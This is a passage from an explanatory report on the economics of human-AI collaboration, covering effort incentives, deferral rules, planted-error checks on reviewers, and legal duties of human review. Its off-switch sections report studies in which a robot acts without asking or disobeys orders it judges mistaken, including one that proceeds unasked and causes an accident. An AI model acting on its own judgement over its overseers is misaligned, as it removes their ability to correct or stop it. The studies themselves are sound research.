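At E = 0.5, the employer should let the employee decide, but only because of the extra effort this brings. Suppose the employer measured the employee's effort while the AI was in charge, found it to be 0.5, and assumed that it would stay there. Letting the employee decide would then seem to earn 0.70, less than the AI's 0.73, and the employer would make the wrong choice. (For this kind of cost function, Athey and colleagues give a simplified condition that would favour the AI here. It seems to turn the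 ratio of the two effort levels upside down, and their own payoff formulas give the figures in the table.)

The table also shows why an employer might hold back a better AI. With an AI that finds the best project three times in four, the employer gets at most 0.84, compared with 0.90 with no AI, because the employee's reduced effort loses more than the AI adds. In this example, the employer gains from an AI only if E is above about 0.89. Athey and colleagues prove that the employer always gains from a better AI if the employee's interests are far enough from the employer's, or if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

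An employer can even gain from an AI whose bias the employee dislikes. Suppose that, at E = 0.5, half of the AI's recommendations were for a project that gave the employer a payoff of 0.8 and the employee nothing. An employee with the final say would raise their effort from 0.75 to 0.88 to avoid depending on the AI, and the employer's payoff would rise from 0.80 to 0.84. In this example, the employer would do better still without the AI, with a payoff of 0.90.

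In the basic model, the AI either identifies the right project or detects that it can't, so it never makes a confident mistake. If employees also had to catch such mistakes, they would have another reason to stay alert.

### When solving a case isn't worth the effort

People with the final say can still save effort by accepting the AI's answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the rule by Bansal and colleagues, under which a person accepts the answer if the AI's accuracy is at least their own minus λ/S. Here λ is the effort cost of solving the case themselves, and S is the difference between what the person gets for a right answer and for a wrong one.

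Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one pays nothing, and a person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving a case. The person is right 80% of the time when they solve the case themselves, and the AI is right 70% of the time. Solving the case earns 4.8 − 1 = 3.8 pence on average after subtracting the effort, and accepting the AI's answer earns 4.2, so the person accepts it. They would do the same whenever the AI's accuracy was above about 63%.

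Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, because accuracy is 10 percentage points lower than it could be. But if a right answer is also worth only 6 pence to the organisation, accepting is the right decision under the ordinary deferral rule, with a human cost of 1/6. The problem arises when the organisation has more at stake than the person does. If a right answer is worth 60 pence to the organisation, solving the case gains it 6 pence for a penny of effort, but the person gains only 0.6 pence.

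One remedy is to pay people a bonus when they solve a case correctly without the AI's answer. A bonus of λ divided by the person's accuracy, here 1.25 pence, exactly offsets the effort on average. The person then accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as accurate as they are.

Holstein and colleagues tried two bonuses on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose their own. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. Another earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more for each image they solved themselves. A third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 more for each image they solved themselves when the AI had low confidence. The maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

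| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer answers, but the evidence on accuracy is weak. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with 60 people per group. Holstein and colleagues report this increase as highly significant, but an effect that small would normally take thousands of people per group to produce their test statistic, so their weighting of the data probably inflated the statistic.

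The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image. An employer who pays for people's time might therefore prefer no bonus to the targeted one, even if the gain in accuracy is real.

Some workers chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. When every image carried a bonus, 45% of the relevant answers were consistent with this behavior, compared with 17% without a bonus. These figures also include workers who solved the image themselves and agreed with the AI, but several workers said they had entered the AI's answer for the money.

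### Fact-checkers who see the AI's assessment

The models above predict that good advice will make people look less carefully. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much this matters in an experiment on fact-checking, which they updated in August 2026. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.)

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. The method depends on one function, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. V(x) already includes the effects of any lost effort or misuse of the advice, so the designer doesn't need to model either separately. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate a statement when that probability is above V(x) and otherwise give it to a person.

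The shape of V(x) also determines whether hiding some of the AI's information would help. If V is convex (curves upward), people do best on average when they see the AI's exact assessment. If more information made people put in much less effort, V could curve downward, and a vaguer assessment would lead to better decisions.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports. For example, it assumes that people are as accurate on statements the AI rates at 0.7 as on an even mix of statements it rates at 0.5 and 0.9, if they are told that the mixed statements are also rated 0.7.

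In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents per right answer plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. GPT-4o supplied the assessments without web access. The estimated V was convex, with a value of 0.62 at x = 0.5, where the AI alone is no better than chance. People did better than the AI for x between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range.

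Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict the accuracy of several policies, then tested five of them on 2,000 new participants that September. The last column shows the average human time per statement, including automated statements, which take none.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
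| People decide everything, with the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything, with the assessment rounded to three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. No prediction was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. People without any assessment did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people, which violates the assumption.

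Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the others added only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who didn't see the assessment knew only that 57% of the statements they received were true. The assessment added so little because V is nearly flat over the uncertain range, so knowing whether x is 0.45 or 0.60 hardly helps.

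### How much effort the advice displaced

People looked less carefully when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when x was 1 than when it was 0.5. Across all statements, however, seeing the assessment reduced the average time by only 8%, from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and reduced web searches through the provided link by 11%.

People's reduced effort had little effect on how much they found out for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it lowered the accuracy of people's own information by 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as probably false. The information in the AI's assessment was worth far more than this loss. An employer in this setting would therefore gain nothing by making the AI vaguer to keep people working, although Athey and colleagues suggest, based on their model, that doing so might sometimes be worthwhile.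 The result might differ in a permanent job, where people have months to learn how rarely checking changes anything.

Most avoidable errors came from overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their insufficient trust in the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem, perhaps because professionals know their own abilities better.

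### Adding a human cost to the automation threshold

The policies in the experiment maximize accuracy without accounting for human time. Agarwal and colleagues say that a designer could include effort in the objective, but they don't calculate a version that does.

If a person's attention costs C per statement, the deferral rule sends a statement to a person only if V(x) − C exceeds the AI's chance of being right. At x = 0.5, the person adds 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, so no statement is worth a person's time if C is above about 0.12. At x = 0.57, V is 0.64 and the person adds 0.07. We can estimate the rest of the range by drawing straight lines between the published points.

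| Human cost, C | Statements that should go to a person |
|---|---|
| 0 | x from 0.33 to 0.69 |
| 0.05 | x from about 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.10 | x from about 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Above 0.12 | None |

A 45-second check at $16 an hour costs 20 cents. C, the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error, is therefore 0.05 if an error costs $4 and 0.10 if it costs $2. A flat fee lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so it doesn't affect whether people should see the assessment.

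Sending the uncertain statements to people without the assessment gained 1.4 points over the AI alone and took 16.0 seconds per statement. That is about 19 minutes of a fact-checker's time for each error avoided, so the policy is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than that.

Better AI makes human checks harder to justify. Agarwal and colleagues kept the same V and replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access.

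| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything with the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but the gain over the AI alone would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. Dividing each gain by the share of statements sent to people gives an average improvement of about 0.05 per human decision with GPT-4o and 0.03 with Sol. Most of the statements sent to people with Sol are near the edges of the range, so even a small penalty for human effort would return them to the AI.

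This estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's assessments as they did to GPT-4o's. It may also understate Sol's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements that Sol had supposedly got wrong and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Paying people to check an AI that is nearly always right

A more accurate AI also makes it harder to reward careful checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes their work in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li extend the paradox to any payment based on whether the final answers are right in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

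Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong and e the probability that the person catches the error, which rises with effort. The final answer is wrong with probability p(1 − e). If the person earns R for each right answer, their expected pay rises with e at a rate of Rp, because checking matters only when the AI is wrong. If the effort costs e²/2 dollars, the person chooses e = Rp, up to a maximum of 1. An employer who wants people to catch half the errors must therefore set R at 0.5/p.

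| AI error rate, p | Pay per right answer needed to catch half the errors | Effort cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $0.125 |
| 1% | $50 | $0.125 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.125 |

The work is equally hard in each row, but the employer pays for every answer the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment proportional to the number of right answers must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a perfect week, may do better, but for a risk-neutral person the payment must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, so it has no upper limit as the AI improves. Checking a random sample of ordinary cases doesn't solve the problem, because the AI is usually right on those too.

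The proof assumes that pay can't go below zero. If fines were allowed, the employer could charge $50 for each missed error at p = 1%. The person would again catch half the errors, and the fines would average 25 cents per case. But few people would accept a job that fined them $50 for one missed error, let alone $500 at p = 0.1%.

The employer may also not need so much effort. At p = 1%, catching half the errors prevents one error in 200 cases, so spending 12.5 cents of effort per case is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $25. If the employer pays $50 per right answer, an error must cost almost $10,000 before the employer comes out ahead. The paradox therefore matters most when errors are rare but serious, because the checks are then worth doing but paying for accuracy makes them far too expensive.

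Yin and colleagues propose planting some cases in which the AI's answer is wrong and the employer knows the right one, and paying the person a bonus for each planted error they catch. If a share ρ of cases are planted and the bonus is b, the person in this example chooses e = ρb, whatever the AI's error rate. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a $10 bonus, e is 0.5 and the bonuses average 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = 25 cents per case.

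Planting errors works only if people can't recognise them without doing the check. An employer can alter the AI's correct answers, but the alterations may look unnatural. Reusing the AI's real past mistakes avoids that problem, but the supply is limited. Planted cases also add to the human effort required, because people spend time on them without producing new decisions.

In simulations, the method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to produce equally precise estimates on election-survey data, and about 70% less on protein data. The simulated workers followed the assumed effort formula exactly, so the savings with real people could be quite different.

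### When good advice ends a useful investigation

Someone who gets advice before investigating may decide that investigating is no longer worth the effort. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this for a fully rational person who interprets the advice correctly. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting the person's effort, as a patient might judge a doctor's decision.

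Advice provably never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as true and false. This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for a broad class of effort costs that depend on how much the investigation reduces uncertainty. V is convex in the fact-checking experiment, as this result would predict.

With three states, advice can do harm. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient.

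| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Not treating is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run some tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average and the tests cost 0.244, which leaves 0.120. Now suppose an AI identifies severe cases perfectly. The doctor treats those patients, for an average value of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Among the remaining patients, tests could at most find the mild cases, which no longer justifies their cost, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of these patients.

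The quality of decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, although the AI's advice is never wrong. Patients with mild conditions are worse off, because the doctor used to find them while looking for severe conditions. But the net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300, because the doctor stops testing and the cost of tests disappears. If the hospital bears that cost and the values in the table cover everything that matters, it should welcome the AI. If the doctor is saving personal effort and patients are worse off for it, the hospital may need to require some tests.

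Advice can also redirect attention. In another example, a person sorts cases into three important categories and a routine one. A correct answer is worth 30 for an important case and 5 for a routine one. When advice says a case is probably routine, the person puts less effort into telling the important categories apart. This lowers decision quality, but only by about 0.6%.

Improving harmful advice a little may not help. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers quality, one can start from no advice and make it steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. Partly informative advice can lead the human to stop investigating before the advice is good enough to replace the investigation.

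Misjudging the AI creates a further risk. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time among projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a larger and more capable AI always raises their joint output. If they overrate it, they reduce their own effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. Telling workers how accurate the AI is might therefore help more than buying a better one.

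### Buying part of a human judgement

An organisation can also reduce the effort it asks of people by having them answer only some of the questions in a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this on peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. A language model assessed all ten, then the system obtained human judgements on a few and predicted the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

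The most useful aspect to ask about has two properties. The human judgement must contain information that the AI's assessments don't, and that information must matter for the final score. In a simple linear model, the value of asking about one aspect is

(effect on the score)² × (variance in the human judgement that the AI's assessments can't explain).

Suppose rigour has an effect of 2 and an unexplained variance of 0.01, while clarity has an effect of 1 and an unexplained variance of 0.09. Asking about clarity is worth 0.09 and asking about rigour only 0.04, because the AI already predicts the human view of rigour well. With several questions, the calculation must also account for overlap between the answers.

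When asked only for a final score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model trained on the AI's ten assessments reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human judgement brought it below 0.55. With two or three human judgements, predictions based on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1 were as accurate as predictions based on all ten human judgements without AI. Predictions based on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash needed four or five human judgements to reach the same accuracy.

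Asking people about the aspects where they were likely to disagree most with the AI worked less well, because some disagreements hardly affect the score. Choosing different aspects for each paper also did worse than asking about the same ones every time, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn a more detailed rule.

These results don't show that reviewers could do 20–30% of the work, because Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the ten judgements from finished reviews rather than asking reviewers separate questions. The reviewers had already formed a view of the whole paper. Their comments on rigour may partly reflect that view, which would make the comments unusually good at predicting the score.

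A reviewer who answers only three questions must still read most of the paper. If reading takes three hours and each judgement takes another ten minutes, cutting the questions from ten to three reduces the time from 280 minutes to 210, a saving of 25%. The saving would be larger when each question needs its own investigation, such as a loan application where one person checks the applicant's income and another values the house.

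## Reasons to defer that measured accuracy misses

A router estimates the human's reward and the policy's reward from past records, and the records can make the policy look better than it is. They may leave out facts that the human used, contain no cases like the new one, or measure something other than what people want. The law sometimes requires a human decision even when the policy is more accurate. Deferring still takes human time in all these situations, so we need to weigh each reason against that time.

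### Facts that only the human sees

When people act on facts they don't record, as the loan officers did with their impressions of applicants, a policy learned from their decisions can seem to earn more than it would if it were used.

Gao and Yin illustrate this with a small example, adapted here to two treatments. All the patients have identical files. Half of them gain 2 from treatment A and nothing from B, and the other half gain 1 from B and nothing from A. A doctor who sees the patients can partly tell the two groups apart and picks the better treatment 80% of the time, so the average gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

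Giving A to everyone would earn an average of 1.0, but the records show an average of 1.6 for A because 80% of the patients who received it were the ones who gain from it. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct this, because the recorded facts are the same for every patient. Consulting the doctor is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.2, but a router that relies on the inflated average would give everyone A even if the doctor's time were free.

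Gao and Yin's method adds a sensitivity parameter, Γ (gamma), which limits how far hidden facts could have shifted the human's choices:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given everything the human saw) / (odds given the recorded facts) ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means hidden facts had no influence. If the doctor gave A to half the patients, Γ = 4 means any particular patient's probability of getting A could have been from 20% to 80%. The weight on that patient's record, ordinarily 2, could then be from 1.25 to 5.

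In each round of training, the algorithm first finds the weights within these limits that make the policy look worst, putting large weights on bad outcomes and small ones on good outcomes. It then adjusts the policy and the router to do as well as possible under those weights, with a penalty of C(x) for each case sent to a person. In the example, the worst-case reward of giving everyone A is 8/(4 + Γ).

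| Γ | Worst-case reward of the policy | Highest human cost at which the doctor looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | None |
| 2 | 1.33 | None |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The true value of Γ here is 4. Setting it lower can make the system miss a good reason to defer, while setting it higher makes the system defer when the benefit doesn't justify the human cost. At Γ = 9 and a human cost of 0.4, it would send every patient to the doctor for a net reward of 0.8, when the policy alone would earn 1.0.

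An analyst can't determine the right Γ from the records, because it depends on facts they don't contain. Gao and Yin suggest using the recorded facts as a guide. The analyst removes one, such as age, and measures how much the estimated odds of each action change. If no recorded fact changes the odds by more than a factor of 2, setting Γ = 4 means assuming that the hidden facts matter a good deal more than any recorded one.

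Two tests of the method, one on loan applications and one on stroke treatment, used simulated decision-makers and a human cost of 0.1. In the lending test, approving a good applicant earned 2 on average and approving a bad one lost 2. The robust combined systems did best when Γ was set correctly. When Γ was too high, they gained less but still beat the fallback policy of never treating or never lending.

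The cost sweep used artificial data and ran from 0 to 0.3. Human-only and every combined system earned less as the cost rose, but the robust combined systems beat all the alternatives at every cost tested. The sweep therefore did not reach the cost at which AI-only would do best. Its design also favoured people, because the hidden fact was which of the two actions was better, and the simulated humans tended to choose that action.

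People may use extra information badly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though the address was a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. People may also ignore what they know. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a judge who fears blame for contradicting an algorithm and so may jail a defendant despite private evidence of low risk. If the reason for deferring is that the person has information the AI lacks, it may be better not to show them the AI's recommendation.

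A better model doesn't remove this reason to defer, because no model can earn more than 1.0 from the file alone. In the earlier test with crowd workers, by contrast, a larger network working alone did almost as well as a small one with human help. The doctor could add the missing fact to the file, but would have to see the patient first, and that may take most of the attention that deferring requires.

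### Cases unlike the training data

A policy can also fail on a case because its training data contained nothing similar. The router may not flag such a case, because it learned from the same records. Gao and colleagues therefore add a detector that compares each new case with the training data. The detector sends unusual cases straight to a person, and the router handles the rest.

The detector measures only how unusual a case is, so its threshold has to account for the cost of human attention. Gao and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest total net reward on a small set of cases collected after the system is in use, subtracting C(x) for each case the detector sends to a person. If people do no better than the policy on unusual cases, the best threshold sends few or no cases to people.

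In one simulation, the test data moved steadily further from the training data, at a human cost of 0.1.

| Size of the shift | Human-only | AI-only | Combined | Combined with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

The simulated people were worse than the policy overall, even after the largest shift, but they were worth using on the least familiar cases. After the smallest shift, the detector slightly lowered the average, by less than the error bars.

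In another test, a policy trained to read handwritten digits was tested on house numbers in street photographs. We can infer from how fast the human-only totals fall as the cost rises that there were about 70,000 test images. The policy read about 9% of them correctly, no better than guessing among ten digits, while the simulated people read about 66% correctly. Deferring to people was therefore better at any cost below roughly 0.58. At a cost of 0.05, the ordinary combined system scored 19,912 because it still used the policy's answers on many images. With the detector, it sent every image to people and scored 43,066.

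The detector also sent nearly everything to people in a test with the real crowd workers from the Focus data. Gao and colleagues had tuned it on 150 new cases. A manager who compared the workers with the policy on those 150 cases would probably have made the same decision without a detector.

The main objection to deferring on unfamiliar cases is that they may be unfamiliar to the person too. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that four-year-olds recognised unusual images better than the best software of the time, but this may not carry over to other tasks or to newer models. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), AI-assisted humans did not beat the AI alone even on cases unlike its training data, though the gap was generally smaller there than on familiar cases. Those people saw the AI's prediction, so we can't infer how well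 they would have done without it.

Unfamiliarity is a reason to distrust the estimate of the policy's reward, but it is not evidence that the human's reward is higher. Suppose the policy's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on unusual cases and the human's falls from 92% to 74%. The improvement from deferring rises from 0.02 to 0.04, which is still less than the cost of the human's attention if that cost is 0.06.

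Hidden facts and unfamiliar cases can occur together. In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, Jesson and colleagues (2021) calculate a range for a treatment's effect that allows for both, and defer whenever the range includes zero. This gave fewer wrong recommendations than allowing for only one. But the rule doesn't account for the human attention that deferring uses, so it defers even when the range is −0.01 to 0.01 and the choice makes almost no difference on average.

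### When the policy is unsure what the human wants

The cases so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to serve a human without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, while switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it, with mean μ. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

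If the robot decides alone, it earns μ by acting or 0 by switching off. If it waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so it earns the average of max(U, 0). This is never lower than μ or 0. The original game has no charge for asking, so the robot should always be willing to wait for a rational human. If the human's answer costs something, the highest fee worth paying is

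E[max(U, 0)] − max(μ, 0),

where E means the average. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the first term is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability and φ is its density. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, so the answer is worth 0.083.

The next table gives the highest fee for σ = 1. It also shows what happens if the human presses the wrong button at random in 5% or 10% of cases.

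| Mean value of the action | Human never errs | 5% random errors | 10% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.359 | 0.319 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 | −0.033 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | −0.092 | −0.193 |

The fee falls quickly because at a mean of 2 the action has only a 2.3% chance of being harmful. Where the fee is negative, asking makes things worse even if it is free, because the good actions the human wrongly stops are worth more in total than the harm the human prevents. This happens once the human's error rate passes about 7% at a mean of 1, or about 0.4% at a mean of 2.

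Errors do less damage if people make them mostly when little is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. For example, a human might be wrong 27% of the time when the action is worth 0.1 or −0.1, but less than 1% of the time when it is worth 0.5 or −0.5. Under their formula, this human is wrong slightly more than 5% of the time at a mean of 0, yet asking is still worth 0.393. At a mean of 2, asking is worth 0.0075, almost as much as with a perfect human. An organisation therefore needs to know which mistakes its reviewers make, as well as how many.

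The value of asking also rises with the robot's uncertainty, σ. At a mean of 2, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the value from 0.0085 to 0.167. An overconfident robot therefore undervalues asking. If the mean and the true σ are both 1 but the robot puts σ at 0.5, it will value an answer at 0.004 instead of 0.083.

These fees apply to asking for a decision, not to keeping a working off switch. In the game, acting at once bypasses the human, but a real system could act without asking and still let a person stop it. That takes nobody's time until someone intervenes. If questions take a lot of human attention, that can justify asking fewer of them, but not removing the switch.

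#### When obedience loses value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a human who gives a series of orders, some of them poor. The robot can follow each order literally, or use all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants and act on that estimate. They prove that always obeying is optimal only if the human always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying. The more often the human errs, the more the robot eventually gains by doing so, though it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

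Under this argument, uncertainty about preferences can justify deferring only for a limited time. Milli and colleagues don't charge a fee for orders, but the fee formula can be applied to their case. As the robot learns, σ shrinks. At a mean of 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the highest fee at which deferring is still worthwhile from 0.083 to 0.004.

But the argument depends on the robot's model of what the human wants. Suppose a passenger cares about speed and scenery, but the car's model includes only speed. The car will treat every scenic route as a mistake and take the motorway. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the human cared about could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robots more obedient.

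Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features in a robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, tests whether a model fitted to that order alone would choose the same action. A model that includes everything relevant nearly always would. If the robot's model often chooses a different action, it is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check raised the reward when features were missing and didn't lower it in the long run when none were.

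#### When the human doesn't take the question seriously

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows the action's value. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the robot some private knowledge too. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Fetching it is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so the proposal looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average.

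The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. Asking costs 100, and an operator who relies on the average will approve anyway, so the robot proceeds without asking and brings down the stack. If the robot and the operator both understand a question as a warning, the operator stops the robot when it asks. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot estimates more than a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator's priorities make the accident a loss of 840. In Tong's example that chance is 50%, and asking whenever there is a fault gains an average of 96 per proposal.

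The same amount of human attention can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how the person interprets the request. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the policy and the human each have information the other lacks, not deferring can be optimal even if the human is fully rational.

### When the law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, although it is often cited as if it did. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

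Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for standalone systems, which include those for recruitment and credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act takes full effect in 2028. The amendment mainly changed deadlines and kept the Act's basic approach, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

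Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, comes closer to a duty to defer. Its original wording gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make automated decisions about contracts easier to justify, so an organisation should check the text in force.

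#### The price of the duty

A legal duty constrains the router by making it defer cases that aren't worth a person's time. Limited capacity has the opposite effect, because it stops the router from deferring cases that are.

In the three-group example with C = 0.06, the best router leaves the 600 easy cases to the policy. Each easy case that the law requires a person to decide lowers the net reward by 0.08, so requiring people to decide every case reduces it from 918 to 870. If an error costs $50, this requirement costs $2,400 per thousand cases, or $4 per easy case. The loss would be 12 units of reward if human time were free and 117 at C = 0.15.

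A right to human review on request is much cheaper, at about $120 per thousand cases if 5% of people with easy cases ask for it. The cost may be even lower, because people the software has misjudged are probably more likely to ask.

Whether the duty is worth its price depends partly on benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. Applicants may value an explanation, or simply having a person judge them. If these benefits are worth more than $4 to the average applicant, human decisions on easy cases are worth their cost. An organisation can include such a preference in the human's reward and weigh it against C, but it must meet a legal duty regardless of C.

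#### Whether a hurried review counts

If reviewers spend 18 seconds on each easy case instead of three minutes, and always accept the software's answer, the duty costs $180 per thousand cases instead of $2,400. Measured accuracy on easy cases also rises from 95% to 97%. An organisation that looks only at cost and accuracy will therefore prefer reviewers who accept every answer to reviewers who actually check the cases.

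A glance at every case would probably not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, carefully checking a sample might provide better oversight than glancing at every case, but it would not meet a duty that covers each decision.

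More time doesn't guarantee a useful review either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring oversight is unlikely to protect people even when reviewers have real discretion, because reviewers are typically wrong when they depart from an algorithm's advice. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. But it also notes recent work in real institutions suggesting that oversight can correct errors, and some of the 62 judges beat the algorithm.

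An organisation can test its reviewers with planted errors, the method the previous section described as a basis for bonuses. It needs to correct these errors before they affect anyone. If reviewers miss nearly all the planted errors, the review is a formality, however long it takes.
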